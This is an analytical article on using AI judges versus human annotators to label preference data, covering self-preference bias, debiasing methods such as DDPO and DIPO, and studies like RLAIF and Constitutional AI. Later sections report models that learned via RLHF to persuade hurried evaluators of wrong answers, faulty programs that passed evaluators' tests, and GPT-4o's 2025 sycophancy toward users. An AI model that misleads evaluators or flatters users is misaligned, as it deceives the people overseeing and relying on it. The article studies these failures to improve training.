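A judge's preference for its own writing is harder to establish, because the writing may be good. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) makes this objection to a study that asked a model whether its own text was better than another model's. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which studies medical answers, instead compares the ranks that different judges give the same answer. If other judges rank a model's answers 2.4 on average, where 1 is best, and the model itself ranks them 1.9, the difference of half a rank is self-preference, however good the answers are. Before making this comparison, the researchers estimate how much the position in which an answer appears shifts each judge's ranks, and subtract that effect.

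The planning data from 2024 allow a rough version of this test. PaLM 2-L chose its own plan over GPT-3.5's on 435 of the 861 pairs, and people chose PaLM 2-L's plan on 442, so the totals show no sign that the model favoured its own style. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) gives 10–25% as the usual size of self-preference, but that range comes from earlier work, so it is a poor guide to recent judges.

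Self-preference may come more from familiarity than from authorship. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes evidence that judges favour text with low perplexity, meaning text to which they assign a high probability. If so, a judge would also favour related models that write similarly, and *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) mentions such a bias towards particular model families. Shuffling the answers removes neither this bias nor a bias towards length.

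### Why agreement doesn't show who is right

If a person and an AI judge are each right on 80% of pairs and make their mistakes independently, both are right on 64% of pairs and both are wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. They would also agree on 68% if one were right on 90% of pairs and the other on 72.5%, because both would be right on 65.25% and both wrong on 2.75%.

In general, if the two sources are right with probabilities $p$ and $s$, the agreement rate $a$ satisfies

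$$2a-1=(2p-1)(2s-1)$$

The agreement rate gives one equation with two unknowns, the accuracy of the human labels and the accuracy of the AI labels, so it can't determine either. If both sources do better than chance, an agreement rate of 68% is compatible with any accuracy from 68% to 100% for either of them.

The difference in accuracy between human and AI labels matters most on the 32% of pairs where they conflict. If both sources are right 80% of the time, each is right in half of the conflicts, so following either one is no better than choosing at random. If one is right 90% of the time and the other 72.5%, the better source is right in 77% of the conflicts. The agreement rate doesn't show which case applies, or whether the person or the AI judge is more accurate.

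The disagreement rate is even less informative when the errors aren't independent. Two sources that are each right on 80% of pairs agree on all of them if they make the same mistakes, and on only 60% if their mistakes never coincide. For instance, people and AI judges might both be misled by a confident tone. With labels from several annotators, a statistical model can estimate how reliable each one is, but it needs assumptions about how their errors are related.

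In the study by Norman and colleagues, two AI judges, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with people about equally often on MT-Bench, 84.1% and 84.9% of the time. On the 350 items of JudgeBench, which have objectively correct labels, Llama chose the right answer 66.4% of the time and Gemini 96.4%. This shows that two judges can agree with people about equally often even when one is much better at spotting a wrong answer. It doesn't prove that Gemini's MT-Bench labels were better, because JudgeBench is harder.

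Another model can't settle which label is right, because it can be wrong just as human and AI labellers can. Djuhera and colleagues scored the answers in open DPO datasets with a separate reward model. In four of the datasets, it scored the chosen answer higher in only 70–80% of pairs. The rate was similar for GPT-4's labels in UltraFeedback and people's labels in HelpSteer. Some evidence supports the reward model's scores, since the researchers used them to select a smaller training set that beat the best single dataset on key benchmarks. But they also selected by prompt quality and task type, so the gain doesn't show how many of the rejected labels were wrong.

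### What can settle a conflict

Labels are easiest to check on mathematical questions with known answers and on code that can be tested. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) used reasoning tasks with known answers to see where an AI judge fails. When two candidate answers differed, Llama 3.3 70B usually chose the correct one on two of the tasks but did little better than chance on a task called Geometric. These errors affected which of 20 prompts the judge chose as best through repeated comparisons. A perfect judge found the best prompt by the fourth round, but on Geometric the prompt Llama chose stayed at about sixth to eighth place. Replacing Llama with Claude 4.5 Sonnet made the choices on Geometric substantially more accurate.

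Known answers can only be used to check whether a response is correct. If the long and short answers about sleep are both accurate, fact-checking can't show which is better. Developers also can't safely assume that a judge with a good record in mathematics is equally good at judging tact.

When answers can't be checked automatically, an expert can compare the human and AI labels without knowing which is which. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) did this for qualitative coding, in which people or models assign themes to passages of text. In 515 comparisons with a clear winner, the expert preferred the human coding 265 times and the LLM coding 250 times, a difference that could be due to chance. The results varied widely between themes. For the theme Tiered Scaffolding, the expert endorsed 86% of the human coding and 27% of the LLM coding. For some other themes, the expert preferred the LLM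 coding even though the human coders largely agreed with each other. A developer could use such a review to decide which source to use for each kind of label.

Still, a second expert might disagree with the first, and expertise has a limited scope. A sleep doctor can judge whether the advice about caffeine is sound, but has no special authority on whether someone lying awake wants a list. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) argues that even when experts compare code, setting one correct label for a subjective choice leads to a paradox. The researchers instead measured how far the experts' ratings were from each other and how far each model's rating was from the experts' average.

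In principle, later outcomes can correct both experts and judges. A developer could randomly assign people the long answer or the short one and ask a week later how they had slept. This takes time, and it needs many participants because each person follows only one answer and sleep varies for other reasons. Someone must also decide which outcome counts. If people slept slightly better after the long answer but disliked reading it, the results alone would not show which answer was preferable. It is even harder to determine whether a blunt reply to a grieving person is better than a gentle one, because that depends on what the reply is for.

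On a question of pure taste, the person who asked is presumably the best authority. But paid annotators usually compare answers to other people's questions, so their labels are partly guesses about what someone else would like, and an AI judge could guess better or worse. Asking the original user would settle only what that user prefers. On a question of values, no annotator, expert or AI judge has the standing to decide alone what a model should do for everyone.

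### When a judge grades its own lessons

Circular scoring occurs when a developer trains a model on an AI judge's labels and then uses the same judge, or a similar one, to grade the result. If the judge favours lists, the model learns to write lists, and its score can rise even as people like its answers less. A high rate of agreement between the judge and people before training offers little protection, because training produces more of the kind of answer on which they disagree.

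In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, PaLM 2-L both labelled the training pairs and graded the trained models. It rated the new method's plans above its own 85.5% of the time, and it rated DPO's plans above its own 83.2% of the time. Both methods learned from the same labels, so comparing them is fairer than relying on either score alone, but a method that copied PaLM 2-L's biases more closely would also score higher. PaLM 2-L's judgements agreed with people's 81.3% of the time, but this doesn't rule out that explanation, because the check used plans by PaLM 2-L and GPT-3.5 and none by the trained models.

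A common precaution is to repeat the grading with a judge from another model family. Wu and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B both to compare answers and to grade the final ones, and found that their gains persisted when they repeated the grading this way. This guards against a judge's preference for its own style, but it can't expose a bias that both families share. To detect that, the developer needs people or checkable answers.

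Galatolo and Beloucif checked their LLM judge against people, but on a very small scale. They trained a simple classifier on a language model's internal activations for 500 labelled pairs, then used it to label up to 50,000 more for preference training. The judge, Qwen 2.5 14B, compared the resulting models with models trained on the original labels or on random ones. The judge hadn't produced the classifier's labels, so the scoring wasn't fully circular, but they acknowledge that relying almost entirely on an LLM judge conflicts with their own argument that such judges are biased. They therefore asked four annotators, none of them authors, to repeat six of the comparisons, and report that the annotators and the judge agreed on which model was better in all six.

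This claim is stronger than their tables support. The figures below show how often the model trained on the classifier's labels won and lost. The rest were ties.

| Model and method | Rival's training labels | Judge: won / lost | People: won / lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, DPO | Original | 24.0% / 67.0% | 21.7% / 60.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B, DPO | Random | 36.0% / 32.8% | 42.0% / 28.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, DPO | Original | 33.6% / 60.6% | 20.9% / 65.1% |
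| Llama 3.2 3B, DPO | Random | 39.2% / 32.6% | 28.1% / 28.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, IPO | Original | 34.4% / 44.8% | 76.2% / 19.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, IPO | Random | 28.2% / 53.8% | 52.6% / 26.3% |

People and the AI judge preferred the same model in only three of the six rows. People were evenly split in a fourth, and in both IPO rows they preferred the model that the judge had rated lower. If ties count as successes, as in the paper's headline figures, five of the six rows match. The reversals also make it harder to rely on Qu and colleagues' finding that IPO lost to DPO, since GPT-5.1 was the only judge in that comparison.

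The sample is too small to tell whether the reversals are real. The table's caption gives 250 comparisons for each cell, but the text gives 250 in total, and the percentages fit a total of 250 better. Any share of 250 must be a multiple of 0.4%, and 76.2% is not. That row exactly matches 16 wins, one tie and four losses out of 21. The last row matches ten wins, four ties and five losses. If people had no preference, a split at least as uneven as ten to five would occur about 30% of the time.

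Even a much larger check of this kind would not measure how often the judge agrees with people, because it compares only overall win rates. A judge can match people's win rate while choosing differently on many individual pairs. To measure agreement, people and the judge have to label the same pairs, and it takes about 250 pairs to estimate an agreement rate near 80% to within five percentage points.

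## Treating human labels as the standard and correcting the AI labels

When a person and an AI judge disagree, a developer can treat the person as right by definition. On this view, preference training exists to give people what they prefer. A human label records that preference, and an AI label is a cheap estimate of it that may be consistently biased. The developer can have people label a small share of the pairs, measure how far the AI labels differ from theirs, and correct for the difference on the remaining pairs. Xia and colleagues built this correction into DPO in February 2026 and called the result Debiased Direct Preference Optimization (DDPO).

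This method of correcting AI labels is adapted from statistics. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to use a machine-learning model's predictions without trusting the model. Suppose a researcher wants the average price of houses in a region, and has predicted prices for 100,000 houses but sale records for only 500. She averages the 100,000 predictions, uses the 500 sales to work out how much the predictions overshoot on average, and subtracts that amount. She needs no assumptions about the model because she can work out its average error from the sales, and a poor model only makes her answer less precise.

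Researchers now use the same correction to evaluate language models from many AI verdicts and a few human ones. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) briefly surveys this growing literature. DDPO applies the correction to a training loss.

### Subtracting the judge's bias

DDPO starts with a large set of $N$ pairs that have AI labels and a small set of $n$ pairs that have human labels. The developer runs the judge on the small set as well, so that each pair in this shared set has both labels. Write $\ell_i(z)$ for the DPO loss on pair $i$ when its label is $z$, with $z_i$ for the human label and $\hat z_i$ for the AI label. The DDPO loss is

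$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DDPO}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{AI set}}\ell_i(\hat z_i)\;-\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{shared set}}w_i\big[\ell_i(\hat z_i)-\ell_i(z_i)\big]$$

The first sum is the ordinary DPO loss on the judge's labels. The second estimates how much the judge's bias has distorted that loss, by comparing the loss under the AI label with the loss under the human label on each pair that has both. The weight $w_i$ is 1 if both sets contain the same kinds of answers.

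On most shared pairs the two labels agree, so the bracket is zero. On a pair where they conflict, let $m$ be the margin in favour of the answer that the person chose. The bracket is then

$$-\log\sigma(-m)+\log\sigma(m)=m$$

Subtracting it rewards a larger $m$. DDPO is therefore ordinary DPO on the AI labels plus a push towards the answer the person preferred on every shared pair where the labels conflict. This push stays the same however large the margin gets, whereas the pull of a label in ordinary DPO weakens as the margin grows.

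Suppose that all the pairs are of one kind. The judge favours answer A on 70% of them, both in the large set and in the shared set, while people favour A on 40% of the shared set. The loss is linear in the labels, so the shares combine in the same way as the losses:

$$0.7-(0.7-0.4)=0.4$$

The corrected target is the human share for A, 0.4, so the best margin is $\ln(0.4/0.6)=-0.41$, which favours B. If the developer instead pooled nine AI labels with each human label, the share for A would be 0.67 and the best margin would be +0.71, which favours A. Adding more AI labels would strengthen the pooled preference for A but wouldn't change the corrected target.

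The AI labels still affect the result. If the judge had favoured A on 72% of the large set, the target would be 0.42, because the shared set would seem to contain slightly too few pairs where A looks good.

The correction can only remove biases that appear in the shared set. If people label 1,000 pairs and only five involve legal questions, those five provide very little evidence of how the judge's preferences between legal answers differ from people's.

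### What the shared set has to look like

The human-labelled answers may come from a different model than the AI-labelled ones. Suppose the judge overrates the long answer by 50 percentage points when that answer is a list and by 10 points otherwise. If the long answer is a list in half the shared pairs, the average error there is 30 points. If it is a list in 80% of the pairs in the large set, the average error there is 42 points, so an unweighted correction from the shared pairs is too small.

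Xia and colleagues fix this by reweighting. For each of the two answers in a shared pair, they divide its probability under the large set's model by its probability under the shared set's model. The pair's weight $w_i$ is the product of the two ratios. If the large set's model is twice as likely as the shared set's model to write one answer and three times as likely to write the other, the pair counts six times.

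These ratios can become extreme for long texts. If one model gives each token a probability only 2% higher than the other does, a pair of 200-token answers gets a weight of about 2,800, so a handful of pairs could determine the correction. The developer also has to estimate the weights if they don't know which model wrote the human-labelled answers. The weights adjust only for differences in the answers, so they don't help if people labelled questions about sleep and the judge labelled questions about diet.

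Correcting an AI judge's labels reliably requires human labels that the judge was not trained on. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) uses house-price data to show that confidence intervals become too narrow when researchers reuse a prediction model's training data for the correction. Similarly, a judge trained on the human labels used to correct it will match them unusually well, so its bias will look smaller than it is. This could happen unnoticed when the human labels come from a public dataset.

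Song and colleagues also found that every method they tried, including using the real measurements alone, gave biased estimates when the chance of a measurement being missing depended on its value. If annotators skip the pairs they find hard, the shared set misrepresents people's preferences, and a correction based on it will carry the same error. A developer who chooses which pairs people label has to allow for that choice too.

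### When the loss has no minimum

A small shared set can push the target outside the range from 0 to 1. Suppose that the judge favours A on 90% of the large set. The shared set has ten pairs, and the judge favours A on eight of them while people favour A on all ten. The target is then

$$0.9-(0.8-1.0)=1.1$$

No model can give A a 110% chance of winning. The slope of the loss is $\sigma(m)-1.1$, which is always below $-0.1$, so the loss falls below zero without limit as the margin grows. In ordinary DPO with unanimous labels, the loss levels off at zero.

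This is normal for individual pairs. *DeDPO* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applied the same correction to image-generation models and rewrote the loss so that each pair has a single target. When people have labelled a quarter of all the pairs, a pair gets a target of 4 if the person chose A and the judge chose B, and −3 in the opposite case. A model that could memorise individual pairs could lower this loss without limit by increasing the margins on pairs where the person and the judge disagree.

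Both papers' proofs exclude this by assuming bounded rewards or margins. In practice, shared features and early stopping limit the margins, as they do in ordinary DPO. A developer could also clip the targets to between 0 and 1, but that would make the correction biased. Because the push on a conflict never fades, when training stops probably matters more for DDPO than for ordinary DPO.

### How many human labels it takes

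Xia and colleagues prove an upper bound on how far DDPO's policy falls short of the best one in average reward. The bound is the sum of three terms:

- The error from the AI-labelled set shrinks with the square root of $N$.
- The error from the shared set shrinks with the square root of $n$ and grows with the square root of the rate at which human and AI labels disagree.
- The error from estimated weights also grows with the square root of the disagreement rate, and vanishes when the weights are known.

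A smaller beta makes all three larger. The disagreement rate matters because pairs with matching labels add nothing to the correction, and so add no noise. If disagreement falls from 40% to 10%, the second term stays the same size with a quarter as many human labels.

The bound leaves out constants, which determine whether the AI labels are worth using. Suppose that people split evenly between A and B, the judge favours neither overall, and the large set is big enough that its noise doesn't matter. Estimating the share of people who prefer A from $n$ human labels alone gives a variance of $0.25/n$. The variance of the corrected estimate is the disagreement rate divided by $n$. At 10% disagreement, the corrected estimate needs 60% fewer human labels for the same precision. At 20%, which is typical of recent judges, it needs only 20% fewer. Above 25%, the developer would get a better estimate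 by using the human labels alone. That threshold is lower on pairs where most people agree.

Statisticians have a remedy for this. *PPI++* (2023), a refinement of prediction-powered inference, gives the predictions an adjustable weight. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) writes the estimate of an average as

$$\frac{\lambda}{U}\sum_{\text{unlabelled}}\hat z_i+\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\text{labelled}}\big(z_i-\lambda\hat z_i\big)$$

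where $L$ and $U$ are the numbers of items with and without human labels. At $\lambda=0$ only the human labels count, and $\lambda=1$ gives the full correction. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, and a suitable choice guarantees that it is no less precise than human labels alone. DDPO in effect sets $\lambda$ to 1, so it has no such guarantee.

### DIPO

Xia and colleagues offer a second method, Debiased Identity Preference Optimization (DIPO), for developers who don't want to rely on the Bradley-Terry model. It builds on the more general idea behind IPO, which is to maximise the chance that a person would prefer the trained model's answer to the reference model's.

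At each training step, the current model writes one answer to each prompt and the reference model writes two. The judge estimates how likely the current model's answer is to beat each of the other two, and averaging these probabilities gives an estimated win rate. DIPO then uses the human-labelled pairs to calculate how much more the judge favours the current model's kind of answer than people do. If the judge's estimated win rate is 72% and it overrates such answers by 9 points, the corrected win rate is 63%. DIPO then updates the model to raise the corrected win rate minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

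The main theoretical advantage is that errors in the judge's probabilities and errors in the estimated weights affect the regret bound only through their product. This bound limits how far the trained policy's win rate falls short of the best one. Errors of 0.2 and 0.1, for example, contribute about 0.02, and if either error is zero, they contribute nothing. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) had already developed a related estimator that does not use the Bradley-Terry model.

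DIPO takes more compute than DDPO because the model has to write new answers throughout training and the judge has to compare them. The weights also become more extreme as the model moves further from the answers that people labelled, so the algorithm clips them to a fixed range. Clipping can bring some bias back, although the theory assumes that it never takes effect.

Xia and colleagues prove that, with enough data, DIPO estimates the win rate more precisely than is possible with human labels alone. But the proof assumes that the judge's estimated probabilities keep getting closer to people's. A judge with a persistent bias towards lists doesn't satisfy that condition, however many pairs it labels.

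### Experiments with flipped labels

For their main experiments, Xia and colleagues started from complete sets of labels that they treated as true. They flipped 40% at random to imitate an AI judge, then restored the true labels on a random 20% of the pairs. They trained DDPO on this mixture and compared it with DPO trained on the pooled labels, about a third of which were wrong, and DPO trained on all the true labels.

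When a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model summarised forum posts at a temperature of 0.1, the win rate was 65.0% with pooled DPO, 78.8% with DDPO, and 80.4% with DPO on all the true labels. DDPO therefore closed about 90% of the gap between pooled DPO and DPO on all the true labels. On a simpler task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, the win rates were 83.9%, 93.3% and 96.1%, so DDPO closed about three quarters of the gap.

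These are large gains over pooling, but the set-up tests only part of the theory. The paper is about bias, but random flips weaken preferences without reversing them. Both sets of pairs also came from the same source, so the reweighting had nothing to correct.

Several tests also used models in place of people. GPT-4o-mini supplied the true labels for the film reviews, though a separate sentiment classifier scored the results. The DDPO tests on summaries and dialogue used the original human labels. DIPO needs labels for newly written answers, so a strong language model replaced people in all its tests.

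Two tests replaced the random flips with a real model's errors. In one, a weak Qwen3 model served as the AI judge and a strong one stood in for the human, and they agreed on 62.4% of pairs. This is close to the 60% that random flips produce, but unlike random flips, the weak model's errors can follow patterns. The other test used DIPO, with Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge and gpt-oss-20b in place of the human, and their agreement was 78.1%. Since gpt-oss-20b also graded the final summaries, the scores measure how well a method recovered that model's preferences and are weak evidence about people's.

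The table gives win rates for this second test and for DIPO on dialogue. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues use the name Sampled IPO for training on a fixed set of pairs with the squared loss. DIPO+ adds the refinement from *PPI++*.

| Task and temperature | IPO, pooled | Sampled IPO | DIPO | DIPO+ | IPO, all true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, 0.1 | 57.2% | 60.1% | 60.3% | 60.5% | 64.8% |
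| Dialogue, 0.7 | 57.4% | 60.0% | 58.8% | 61.3% | 69.2% |
| Summaries, 0.1 | 77.6% | 76.7% | 79.0% | 82.4% | 84.3% |
| Summaries, 1.0 | 65.5% | 74.6% | 67.8% | 73.1% | 82.7% |

Xia and colleagues emphasise that DIPO beat pooled IPO in every row. The evidence that it improves on Sampled IPO is much weaker, since plain DIPO lost to Sampled IPO in two of the four rows, and even DIPO+ lost when the summaries were generated at the higher temperature.

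### Would the human labels have been enough?

Xia and colleagues compare DDPO with training on pooled labels and with training on a full set of true labels. They leave out the most important comparison, which is with training only on the fifth of the pairs that have true labels, without the judge's labels.

When 40% of the AI labels are flipped at random, they should be nearly worthless. In the simple case of an even split, with the experiment's numbers of pairs, the full correction has about 1.5 to 1.9 times the variance of human labels alone, depending on whether the large set includes the shared pairs. Even with the best choice of $\lambda$, about 0.16 to 0.2, the AI labels would reduce the variance by only 3%. So the AI labels probably don't explain DDPO's result on summaries. More likely, a fifth of the true labels was enough to get close to 80%, and DDPO did well because it cancelled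 most of the damage from the flipped labels. Fine-tuning a language model is more complicated than estimating a share, so only the missing run could confirm this.

Pham and colleagues did include such a run. They had human labels for 1,250 pairs of images and used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that can read images, to label another 3,750. They trained two image generators, SD1.5 and the larger SDXL, on two datasets. The table shows the results by PickScore, a score from a model trained on people's choices between images.

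| Dataset and generator | 1,250 human labels only | Pooled | Corrected | 5,000 human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiFA-5K, SD1.5 | 21.76 | 21.71 | 21.91 | 21.88 |
| FiFA-5K, SDXL | 22.57 | 22.61 | 22.83 | 22.84 |
| HPDv2, SD1.5 | 21.61 | 21.69 | 21.66 | 21.61 |
| HPDv2, SDXL | 22.48 | 22.52 | 22.55 | 22.53 |

The corrected model beat the one trained on human labels alone in all four rows. The differences are small, but larger than the variation between random seeds, which was only about 0.01. HPDv2 isn't very informative, because even four times as many human labels hardly changed the score there. On FiFA-5K, the correction did about as well as labelling every pair by hand.

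The AI labels may not account for all of this gain. Pham and colleagues repeated the experiment with labels from CLIP, an older model that agreed with people on only about 50% of pairs, the rate expected by chance. In three of the four settings, the corrected model then scored about the same as with human labels alone, as expected if CLIP's labels add nothing. But for SD1.5 on FiFA-5K it scored 21.90, almost exactly what it scored with Qwen's labels. Labels at chance level carry little or no information about what people like, so the gain in that setting probably has another cause, perhaps training on more images. SDXL on FiFA-5K gives the best evidence that AI labels help, because Qwen's labels raised the score by 0.26 and CLIP's didn't raise it at all.

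Pham and colleagues also compared Qwen's errors with random ones. Qwen agreed with people on about 80% of the pairs in FiFA-5K, so they flipped 20% of the human labels at random. With SD1.5, using these labels instead of Qwen's lowered the corrected model's score from 21.91 to 21.72, slightly below the 21.76 from human labels alone. They argue that their method works better on errors that follow a pattern, because a sample of human labels can reveal it. But pooled DPO's score fell by about as much, from 21.71 to 21.49, so the correction's advantage over pooling was roughly the same for both kinds of error. Perhaps Qwen made most of its mistakes on pairs where the images were almost equally good, so these mistakes did little harm to either method.

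In a further comparison on 200 prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the corrected SDXL model's images over those of the model trained entirely on human labels about 57% of the time on general preference and visual appeal, and chose the latter's in most of the remaining cases. If human labels are the standard, a method that approximates them with a quarter of the data shouldn't beat the full set by so much. Gemini may score some image qualities the same way Qwen does, which would be the circular-scoring problem again.

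### When people share a bias

Comparing a judge with human labels is a better way to find its bias than guessing. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested a method that removes a judge's preference for length. The method improved results on a benchmark whose human labels don't reward length. But on SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries, people's quality scores had a correlation of 0.79 with length, and removing the preference reduced the method's success at finding the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43. A developer can use a sample of trusted labels to check whether people's scores reward length.

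But people can be biased too, and DDPO takes their labels as they are. *BA-DPO* (2026) argues that preference training treats every label as evidence of quality, so biases that annotators share don't average out. The trained model learns and amplifies them. Suppose that paid annotators skim both answers about sleep and choose the longer one because it looks thorough, while the judge chooses the shorter one because half of the longer one is padding. DDPO would treat the conflict as the judge's bias and push the model towards the padded answer, and a larger shared set would only make that push more precise.

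## The case for trusting the AI label over the human one

If annotators reward padding, correcting AI labels towards theirs makes the model worse. The opposite policy is to keep the AI label when the two disagree. Developers who train open models almost entirely on AI labels have in effect chosen this policy, though probably more to save money than because they think it works better.

A paid annotator has a few minutes to compare two long answers, may know little about the subject, and usually earns nothing extra for looking up a dubious figure. A model can read both answers in full, apply the same written standard to every pair, and run code or a search if the developer allows it. Suppose the long answer about sleep calmly and confidently recommends ten times the usual dose of a supplement. A tired annotator could easily miss the error, but a model that has learned the usual dose would probably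 catch it, so the developer seems to have little reason to prefer the annotator's label on such a pair.

### Constitutional AI and the first direct comparison

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) kept human labels for helpfulness but used a model's labels for harmlessness. They wrote 16 short principles, most of which were differently worded instructions to choose the less harmful answer. The model in training wrote two answers to each prompt designed to provoke bad behaviour, and a judge model compared them using one randomly drawn principle. The researchers used the judge's probability, a number between 0 and 1, as a soft label instead of recording a single choice. They trained a reward model on about 135,000 human comparisons and 183,000 AI comparisons, then used reinforcement learning to train the language model against it.

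Crowdworkers found the model trained on AI harmlessness labels less harmful than one trained on human labels, and about as helpful. It was also less evasive, and tended to explain why it wouldn't help instead of changing the subject. But the researchers had told these crowdworkers to prefer the more thoughtful reply when two replies were equally harmless. The annotators who wrote the older human labels had no such instruction, and had probably rewarded evasion. Part of the AI label's advantage may therefore have come from better instructions, which people could have followed too.

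In *RLAIF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared the two sources more directly. They trained one model on human labels and another on labels from PaLM 2 L, then asked people to judge the results. On summaries of Reddit posts, people preferred the model trained on AI labels to the starting model 71% of the time, and the model trained on human labels 73% of the time. When people compared the two trained models with each other, they preferred each 50% of the time. On helpful dialogue, people preferred the AI-label model to the starting model 63% of the time, and the human-label model 64% of the time. The AI labels did better only on harmlessness, where people rated 88% of the replies harmless, against 76% with human labels. Both studies used reinforcement learning, so neither shows how DPO would have performed with the same labels.

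People liked the summary model trained on AI labels as much as the one trained on human labels, even though PaLM 2 L agreed with the human labels on only about 78% of pairs. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) cites earlier work for the view that AI labels can replace human ones for text with little loss, and it reports a finding that may explain the tie. People agreed more with each other when AI ratings clearly separated two responses. Many conflicts may therefore fall on pairs where people are split anyway, so that choosing either label does little harm.

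Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) later questioned where the gains from AI labels come from. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, they noted that developers often used a weaker model to write the example answers for imitation and a stronger one to supply the preference labels. When the stronger model wrote the examples instead, imitation alone beat the existing pipelines. In those cases, preference training had mostly been an indirect way to copy the stronger model. Copying can't explain all the gains, though, because Lee and colleagues also tried a judge no larger than the model in training, and people still preferred the result to the starting model 68% of the time.

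### When people approve of wrong answers

A tie gives the developer no reason to overrule a person. For that, human labels have to be worse in some way that matters.

There is some evidence that presentation sways people. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants rated human and AI annotations about equally when judging them sentence by sentence. But when asked which annotator they preferred overall, 43.9% chose the AI and 23.4% the human, apparently because the AI's work was tidier and easier to follow. Those are reasonable things to like, but they don't make the annotations more accurate. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies which found that people approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or wordy.

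Wen and colleagues studied what happens when a model trains on this kind of approval. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model answered questions about stories of about 5,000 tokens, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote programs. Both were trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using rewards meant to imitate human approval. The story task's rewards came from two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of such arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models. The programming task used no human labels in training. It rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because people checking programs wrote only 2.4 simple tests on average.

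People judged work the models produced before and after training, with three minutes for each story question and ten for each program. Their approval rose after training, but the work's correctness barely improved.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | People's error rate, before and after | Wrong answers people approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
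| Stories, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The 58.5% error rate is the most alarming number here. People were choosing between two answers, so random choice would have been wrong only half the time. If labels are wrong more often than not, DPO would train the model to prefer the wrong answer, however many labels the developer collected.

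The time limit explains a good deal. Reading 5,000 tokens in three minutes requires about five times the normal reading speed, so people had to rely on the model's argument and whatever they could skim. In the programming task, the trained model's faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. One of them passed only 26.8% of the official tests, yet it was harder to catch than the untrained model's faulty program, which passed 58.3%.

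How much of this would happen in ordinary training is disputed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the original code cut the stories off so early that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models never saw the stories. A model that can't find the right answer but is rewarded for sounding right can learn little except how to persuade. Chandna and colleagues reran the setting that used the general reward model, with a newer language model that could take in the whole story, and gave the reward model the story too. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they restored the truncation and again withheld the story from the reward model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original decline also depended on other details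 of the set-up.

A version of the critique on the LessWrong forum, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that truncation is common in popular training software, and that they deliberately withheld the story from the task-specific reward model because people with limited time can't check a long source either. The second point fairly describes many annotators, but the paper presented its set-up as standard practice and didn't mention the missing story.

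Nobody has repeated the human part of the study with the faults fixed. The study still shows that hurried people approved persuasive wrong answers at high rates, but the claim that ordinary training on human feedback produces such answers by default now has much weaker support. The critique also shows that machines can have the same problem, since the reward model rewarded persuasion because it had nothing to check the arguments against. An LLM judge that compares two answers about a document without seeing the document also has nothing to check them against.

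A judge that does have the document can be much better than a hurried person. On hard questions from the same collection of stories, GPT-5-mini answered 80.6% correctly, compared with 61.1% for a majority vote of lay people (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*).

### The GPT-4o update

On 28 April 2025, OpenAI began to roll back an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it had made the model too eager to please. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI had finished releasing the update three days earlier.

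*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's account of its April update to ChatGPT. OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with reinforcement learning, scoring their answers with several reward signals whose weights shape the result. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked good alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably added to the shift towards sycophancy because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

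This was not DPO, and a thumbs-up rates one answer without comparing it to another. But pooling labels can cause a somewhat similar problem, because even a slightly wrong new source can do damage if it reduces the influence of a source that was correcting a particular fault.

The episode is good evidence against taking quick approval at face value, but much weaker evidence for trusting AI labels, since OpenAI doesn't disclose whether its primary signal came from people, models or both. The problem didn't show up in OpenAI's automated evaluations, which looked good, or in its trial with a small group of users, who seemed to like the new model. The warning came from expert human testers who had spent time with the model and thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI overruled them because the evaluation and trial results were positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

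### How often the AI label is right in a conflict

Studies of human-AI complementarity estimate more directly when to trust each source. They compare people's and models' answers to the same questions, which have known answers, to find those that only one of them gets right. The tasks mostly involve answering questions rather than labelling preference pairs, so the studies measure the accuracy that labels depend on more than the labels themselves.

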